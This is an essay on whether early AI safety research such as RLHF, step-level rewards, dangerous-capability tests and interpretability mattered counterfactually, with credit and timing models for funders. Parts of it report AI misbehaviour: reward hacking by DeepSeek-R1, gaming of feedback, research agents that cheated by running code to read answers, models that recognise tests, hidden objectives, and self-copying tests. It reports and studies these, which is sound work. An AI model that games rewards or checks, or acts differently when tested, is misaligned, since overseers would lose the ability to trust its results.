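A language model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and developers may encourage this if they reward only correct answers. Rewarding each sound step encourages the model to show work that people can follow.

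In *The spectrum* (April 2022), the non-profit research organisation Ought made the safety case for judging an AI system's process instead of its results. It argued that systems trained on results would eventually learn to game the measurements, possibly with catastrophic consequences. Ought thanked Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher, for discussions. Holden Karnofsky also wrote about the idea and said he had got it mainly from Christiano, according to *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

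In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, including Irving, published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an experiment that trained models on school mathematics problems. They gave safety reasons, including the danger that a system might influence people or tamper with its feedback to get a better rating.

A model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and one rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% wrong. But when the final answer was right, the first model had still made a mistake in its reasoning 11.4% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the second. The best system, which added a reward model, got 12.7% of final answers wrong and made reasoning mistakes in 3.4% of the solutions it got right.

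Some of the reward models were trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. But the best system used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Reward models of this type agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they had learned from only 77% of the time, apparently because checking the working was easier than solving the problem. A company reading this could have concluded that it didn't need to pay people to check every step, at least in mathematics.

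Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft had already worked on the same problem because they wanted more accurate answers. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, June 2022) describes how they labelled steps automatically by comparing wrong solutions with right ones. If a step in a wrong solution never appeared in a right one, their program marked it and every later step as wrong. When Uesato and colleagues tried this method, their model got 15.9% of answers wrong, compared with 14.1% when people labelled the steps.

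OpenAI then spent far more on human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. When the researchers used these scores to choose among many candidate solutions, the chosen one was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. They said the method made models more reliable and had advantages for alignment, because people could more easily follow the reasoning it rewarded.

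Companies have since found it easier to check final answers than individual steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried rewarding steps early in its work on R1 but dropped the method. Its researchers found it hard to define a step outside mathematics or to tell whether one was correct, and they expected the model to exploit any learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model exploiting a learned reward for helpfulness. Its reward scores rose while its performance on programming problems fell.

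Step rewards are still used, mainly as a supplement. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on them as the main reward, for the same reason DeepSeek gave. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic way to produce the labels. A model writes several endings to an unfinished solution, and the latest step's score is the share of endings that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the score is 0.75. These labels are cheap, but no person has judged whether the step makes sense, which was what safety researchers cared about.

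DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language so that it would be readable, although a test on a smaller model showed slightly worse results in programming. Users can read the reasoning too, so this may have been a product decision.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, researchers give a model tools and a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. The developer can use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections.

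Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, now called METR, in 2022 at the research centre that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group tested whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves to other computers, which would be signs that a model might escape human control. The group found that they could not.

Companies already had people try to provoke offensive answers, and security firms had long tested ordinary software by attacking it, so somebody would surely have tested whether language models could help hackers. It is harder to find anyone outside the safety community who was about to test whether a chatbot could copy itself. No customer needed to know, and a bad result could only delay a release.

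The largest developers now run these tests routinely and report them in system cards, documents published with new models. In May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Governments also run tests. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so less than three weeks later.

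### Interpretability

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 AI safety paper with Amodei and Christiano, led much of the early work on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field look for parts of a network with understandable functions, to work out how it produces its answers. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published "Circuits", a series of articles about networks that recognise images. He then helped found Anthropic, where a team began applying the approach to language models in 2021.

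Researchers outside AI safety also studied the inside of neural networks. By 2013, university researchers were visualising what individual parts of image-recognition networks responded to, and a field called explainable AI studied how to give reasons for a system's decisions. Much of that work aimed to explain a single decision, for instance to someone refused a loan. Olah's group was more ambitious, but it had more predecessors than the people who tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

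Companies sold chatbots for years without understanding how they worked, so the product didn't depend on interpretability. Developers have since used it in safety checks. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

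In May 2026 Anthropic described a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, which it had used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The text suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real conversations. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave better when tested, so developers have a practical reason to examine its internal activity. But they mainly need this information to find out whether the model is safe, and they could sell the model without knowing that.

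### Does demand make a practice replaceable?

| Practice | Early safety work | Who else was close | Did a company need it to sell a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Translation and summarisation researchers; later Google | Not at first, but it helped companies compete |
| AI feedback | Anthropic, 2022 | Google, building on Anthropic's work | No, but it saved money |
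| Step rewards | Ought and DeepMind, 2022 | Peking University and Microsoft | No, checking final answers was usually enough |
| Dangerous-capability tests | ARC Evals, 2022 | Security testers for hacking; nobody obvious for self-copying | No |
| Interpretability | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | University researchers and the explainable AI field | No |

The cases fit the hypothesis loosely. Tests for self-copying had the least commercial value and no obvious rival, while Google took up AI feedback quickly because it was cheap. Interpretability fits less well, since academics were curious about neural networks regardless of commercial value. Five successful practices are also a small and biased sample, and some may have had obscure rivals.

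Weak demand for a practice makes it less likely that someone else will develop it, but also less likely that companies will use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have developed a popular method in time, and 100 products use it. The early researchers can expect to have changed ten products. If the chance is 80% for an unpopular method but only five products use it, the researchers can expect to have changed four. Step rewards were closer to the second case, because companies had a cheaper way to get correct answers and little reason to pay people to judge each step.

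If governments or public promises led 50 products to use the unpopular method, the expected number would rise to 40. Safety research should therefore matter most for practices that companies adopt even though customers don't ask for them. Dangerous-capability tests are the closest example.

### Would customers and regulators have asked for the same things?

A sceptic could reply that safety researchers only anticipated ordinary demands. Customers don't want a system they can't understand or trust, and governments regulate dangerous products. Investors seem to think there is a market for meeting these demands. Four companies that protect AI systems against attack have raised about $220 million, and Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, bought one of them, Protect AI, for $634.5 million. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, raised $50 million.

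This is good evidence that companies would have paid for some tests and explanations, but customers would probably have demanded a different set of tests. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it will leak customers' data. The bank has much less reason to pay to learn whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, because other people would bear most of the harm.

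Regulators are a better answer to that problem. In 2021, before ARC Evals existed, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would require testing for high-risk uses such as hiring. Governments also have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and weapons. Once chatbots became capable enough, some government would probably have tested whether they could help with either, though perhaps only after a serious incident.

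Government demand was connected to safety research, however. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Irving became chief scientist at its British counterpart. If safety researchers helped to persuade governments to set up these institutes, or showed them what to test, the institutes don't prove that the tests would have happened without those researchers. The researchers' largest contribution may have been to have tests ready in 2023, and to include risks such as loss of control that a regulator might have left out.

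### What the growth of the field can tell us

Two projects in 2026 counted safety research as a whole. One covered all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at three of the main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and the annual share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

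Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Tests for dangerous capabilities had only 55, partly because companies and institutes often publish them as reports instead of conference papers. The boundaries between classes are also unclear, since a paper on explaining a network's decisions could belong in either of two classes, and researchers may say little in an abstract about why they did the work.

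The project also searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. The search missed some links, so the true figures are higher. The decline could mean that outsiders would have taken up these subjects anyway, or equally that they came because the early researchers had shown that the subjects were worth studying.

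The other project traced the history of safety research through 323 events and added up 79 grants worth about $764 million. Interpretability received only about $1 million of that, while evaluations received about $97 million. Nearly all the evaluation money came in 2024 and 2025, mostly from governments. These figures leave out what companies spend on their own researchers, which probably explains how interpretability could grow with so little grant money. They include some budgets that governments had announced but not yet spent.

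The same project found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of that growth followed ChatGPT. We would expect this whether early safety research created the subject or companies wanted better chatbots and would have found the method themselves, so we can't tell from the rise in papers which explanation is right.

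## What the answer implies for paying for safety research early

If companies would otherwise have had RLHF two to four years later, the money spent on it from 2017 mostly made it available sooner. Whether that was worth the money depends on what people did with the extra time and what the same researchers could have done instead.

### What a head start is worth

We can write the value of getting a method early as

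value = usable months × worth of each month + lasting changes − cost of faster AI progress

A month gained by having the method early is usable if researchers spend it on work that needs the method, such as the debate experiments Irving had planned. The month is worth the value of that work minus the value of what those researchers would otherwise have done. Some changes last even after everyone else has caught up, including the form of the method, such as whether companies train on considered judgements or on clicks, and the skills of the people who learned to use it. Paying for the research early also does harm if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

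The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose RLHF arrives 36 months early, and each usable month is worth 2 points. The lasting changes add 10 points and faster AI progress subtracts 10, so those two cancel.

| When follow-up work can start | Usable months | Value of follow-up work | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| After 24 months | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| After 36 months or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

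The same speed-up is worth either 72 points or 0, depending on whether anyone could build on it. If we subtracted 30 points for faster AI progress instead of 10, the totals would be 52, 4 and −20.

Faster AI progress leaves safety researchers less time to work, so we can measure the loss in person-weeks, the same unit as the benefit. Christiano has argued that bringing forward a moment like ChatGPT's release by a week did not do major harm, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. Suppose there were 50 of them before ChatGPT and 1,000 afterwards (these numbers are also invented). If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by four weeks, the low end of what Habryka's figures imply, the loss would be 200 person-weeks of safety work if those weeks came from the earlier period and 4,000 if they came from the later one. A team of ten that got RLHF two years early would gain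 at most 1,040 person-weeks of follow-up work, which is more than the first loss but less than the second. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, as Christiano guessed, the gain could exceed the loss in either case.

If ChatGPT only made people notice AI sooner, the lost weeks came from the quiet period. If it also made companies race, as Habryka feared, some of them will come from the end, when Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen.

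### Credit when two groups could each have done the work

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on charitable giving, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who measures the good a person does by their counterfactual impact. That measure gives an odd result when two groups could each have done the same job.

Suppose that OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at Google would each have developed RLHF by the same date, and that having it by then is worth 100 points. Without OpenAI's researchers, the world still gets 100 points from Google's team, so the researchers' counterfactual impact is zero, and the same reasoning gives zero for Google's team. Yet if neither group had existed, the world would have lost all 100 points. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, where Newton and Leibniz both have zero counterfactual impact.

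Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To calculate it, we imagine the groups joining one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each group adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | OpenAI's researchers add | Google adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers first | 100 | 0 |
| Google first | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The shares now add up to the total, and equal contributors get equal credit. The calculation also works if one group is slower. Suppose Google would have needed three more years, and the delay would have reduced the method's value to 40 points. OpenAI's researchers add 100 if they join first and 60 if they join second, so they get the average, 80. Google adds 40 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it gets 20. Google receives credit for a project it never ran, which seems wrong if we want to know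 whom to thank. Sempere accepts a similar result in an example where a charity spends $1 million on malaria nets, and a government department that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them still gets a quarter of the credit.

Blame works the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, though one copy would have done all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame. Someone who defends early RLHF research by saying that others would soon have made chatbots profitable is judging it by its counterfactual impact. By the same measure, the researchers can't take much credit for the method's benefits if others would have produced them just as soon.

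Sempere also wants people to choose projects by Shapley value. In his example, 20 people can each do a project worth 10 points alone, or all join one that is worth 100 points and needs every one of them. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so people who choose by counterfactual impact all join and produce 100 points in total. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 alone, so people who choose by Shapley value work alone and produce 200.

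The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this advice fails once other people have made their decisions. Suppose a project needs $2,000 and is worth 15 points, and another donor has already paid half. You can finish it with your $1,000, or spend the money on something else worth 10 points. If you count only your half of the 15 points, you will choose the other option and leave the world 5 points worse off. Ord proposed treating decisions already made as fixed and dividing credit only among those still deciding. If you are the only one left, your Shapley value equals your counterfactual impact. Others replied that this is the correct way to use Shapley values, and that large funders keep reacting to one another, so few of their decisions are fixed.

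A group's share of the credit also doesn't show a funder how much difference paying for it would make. Two groups get half the credit each whether either could do the whole job alone or both are needed. If one group is already going ahead, funding the other adds nothing in the first case, but the whole result depends on it in the second.

Research is also uncertain, which makes a backup useful. Commenters in a related debate discussed three teams that each have a 50% chance of finding a solution by a different route. Suppose a solution is worth 8 points and each attempt costs 2. A team that expects the other two to go ahead would raise the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%. That gain is worth only 1 point, less than the attempt costs, so the team drops out. If all three reason like this, nobody tries. If each team instead uses its Shapley value, here an equal share of the expected 7 points,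 it expects about 2.3 points. All three then try, spending 6 points to gain an expected 7. They would do better to agree on one or two attempts, either of which gives an expected surplus of 2 points.

In 2017 a funder would have had few people to talk to, since there is no public sign that any other company was planning to train large language models on human preferences. A sensible funder would have estimated the chance that someone else would finish the work in each later year, and counted only the expected time saved. Shapley values are more useful once the work is done. EA Forum's *Shapley values*, a short reference article, suggests using them to adjust impact estimates so that several groups don't each claim full credit for the same result.

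### Early or late

Even if nobody else is about to do the work, a funder may do better to wait. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers when people should work on risks of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Ord's main reason for delay is that we see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that they worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

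Other kinds of work also gain from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out soon. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work in later decades. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of needed a couple of years at most.

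When he wrote, the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he expected to have at least 25 years. He recommended building up the field first and leaving most of the specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable among academics.

By this standard, RLHF was partly the kind of research to postpone, since mainstream researchers would probably have done it anyway. But it was also a first step toward debate and amplification, and it trained people who later ran similar projects at DeepMind and Anthropic. RLHF became commercially important eight years after Ord's essay, so a funder who had put off all specific research for two decades would have missed the period when few people besides safety researchers worked on it.

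Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave more weight to the chance that powerful AI would arrive soon, because few people would then have had time to work on safety and each would have mattered more. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra year is worth about ten times as much in the smaller field.

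He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of the first kind is the product of three ratios. They compare how likely the early date is, how well researchers can see what would help, and how much more work people will have done in total by the later date. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians give

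0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So work aimed at the early date was about three times as valuable, even though that date was less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, he assumed that early work attracts more work and that the total keeps growing exponentially. With the median estimates, the value of early work relative to later work was then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at the later date was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

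Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave widely different estimates. Combining the lowest ones for the first model gives an answer of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He cautiously concluded that neither kind of work was many times better than the other, and that people might be neglecting the early dates.

In the first model, early work is valuable only because it adds to the total done before people need the solution. If powerful AI arrives in 2035, a researcher-year in 2017 adds as much to that total as one in 2034, and the later one is probably better targeted. Early RLHF research would have been most valuable if powerful AI had arrived before many companies took up the subject after ChatGPT. That didn't happen, but a funder in 2017 couldn't have ruled it out.

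Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. It roughly estimates that funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, funding grows more than sixfold in six years. If safety work grows at a similar pace, Cotton-Barratt's assumption implies that a dollar spent early is worth considerably more than one spent late, unless the later dollar is much better targeted.

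### The case for waiting

Christiano thinks the most convincing argument against the impact of his early work is that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models. He wanted RLHF largely as a step towards more elaborate methods such as debate, but most of that follow-up work didn't do well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and methods that split a task into parts to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100.

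If he is right, most of the months that early RLHF gained were unusable for its main purpose. He did not say when the follow-up work began to succeed. Suppose it was 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The early work then gained researchers a year or two of usable time if companies would otherwise have had RLHF in 2024 or 2025, but none if Schulman would have developed it at OpenAI by 2022.

Christiano still defends the research, partly because he thinks it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems, or to interest other people in them, before solving the basic ones. He also thinks researchers learn more by building and studying a system than by arguing about how it would fail. He says much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. The 2017 experiments showed that it didn't, at least for simple tasks. In Ord's terms, this was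 a change of course, and it was useful even though debate wasn't ready.

That defence applies better to the first project than to the three years of language work that followed. Researchers did learn from the language work that careless labelling can ruin a reward model, and that a policy trained too hard against one produces answers people dislike. But if they had no immediate use for these lessons, they could have learned them later from a company's system.

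Christiano's other main reason is practical expertise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of those plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps. A safety community that avoided everything useful might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to carry out any later plan.

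The history partly supports this, since Irving took his experience to DeepMind and helped build GopherCite and Sparrow there. But Meta adopted RLHF within a year of choosing a different approach, without any known staff from the early projects, so the skills seem to have been fairly easy to learn once the method was public. The early teams' advantage was probably greatest in research that no company was doing, such as their plans for helping people judge answers they couldn't check themselves.

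Critics of the early work, such as Nielsen, also object that it made AI systems easier to sell. Christiano replies that RLHF doesn't seem to add the most directly dangerous abilities. He compares holding it back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might suit someone who wants lower taxes, but it would probably make taxes more harmful to society. The comparison is persuasive only if the extra danger from better products is small, which his critics dispute.

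Safety work can also make a product seem ready for release. Nobody could sell a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a child, so a company would have to fix that fault first. If a worse fault appears only in more powerful robots, the fix helps the company reach that worse fault sooner. The company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may accept more risk than the public would. RLHF seems open to this objection because it trains a model to avoid answers that look bad to people, even when they judge wrongly. Christiano answers that companies would have covered up most of the same problems with cruder fixes. Google's filtering of LaMDA's replies and Microsoft's limits on conversations with Sydney suggest that he is right.

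A funder persuaded by the case for waiting could still pay for the parts of RLHF that companies have less commercial reason to develop. Redwood Research, a non-profit safety organisation, tried to make a reward model's errors extremely rare, which is more than an ordinary chatbot needs. Christiano's list of promising work includes research on very rare failures and on questions where human judges can't easily tell which answer is correct.

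### When AI systems can do the later work

Ord warned in 2014 that later tools might make early research look wasteful, and by 2026 Anthropic was testing a tool that could have that effect. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

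The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method made no statistically significant difference. Some agents also cheated. One was supposed to find a way to train a model to judge whether code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the answer.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader study of ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on a small open model in about half an hour, and tried again. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents'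 best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and that the human ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The check for side effects was also weak. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, several by about ten points, but the check was designed to catch only larger drops.

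Agents are still much cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour and the agents cost about $4 an hour, so the same money buys 37 times as many agent hours. The $4 doesn't include the computing needed for training. The earlier study's figure of $22 an hour does, and at that rate the ratio is about seven.

Such cheap labour limits how long a new head start can last. If agents would find a training method in 2027 anyway, a person who finds it in 2026 gains at most a year, even if other people would have taken much longer. Funders therefore have less reason to pay people to try variations of a known method and score them on a known test. RLHF is different because its head start came between 2017 and about 2025, before agents could do this kind of research.

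Early research can also make later work more productive. The agents mostly refined methods they had read about. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. For power seeking, 95% trained on preferences, mostly with DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues had derived from RLHF. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The agents had probably also learned about many older papers in pretraining, and if so, the test understates how much they depended on earlier research.

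They didn't depend on it completely. When Chen and colleagues made two agents reject ideas that weren't new enough, those agents did at least as well on the main score. In simulated conversations, the new method was much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

The agents in both studies also needed a target, and people supplied it by choosing tests that a computer could score. Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. If so, early money should achieve more when spent on good tests than on new training methods. The same should be true of money spent on problems where people can't yet recognise a right answer, which Christiano's team hoped to reach through debate and amplification.

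Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found data that brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The same kind of audit was used to guide the search and measure the result, so the data may have suited the audit better than it would suit real use.

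The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those. Extra agents can run more of these long trials at once but can't shorten them, so researchers who need several rounds of results, each building on the last, still have to start early.
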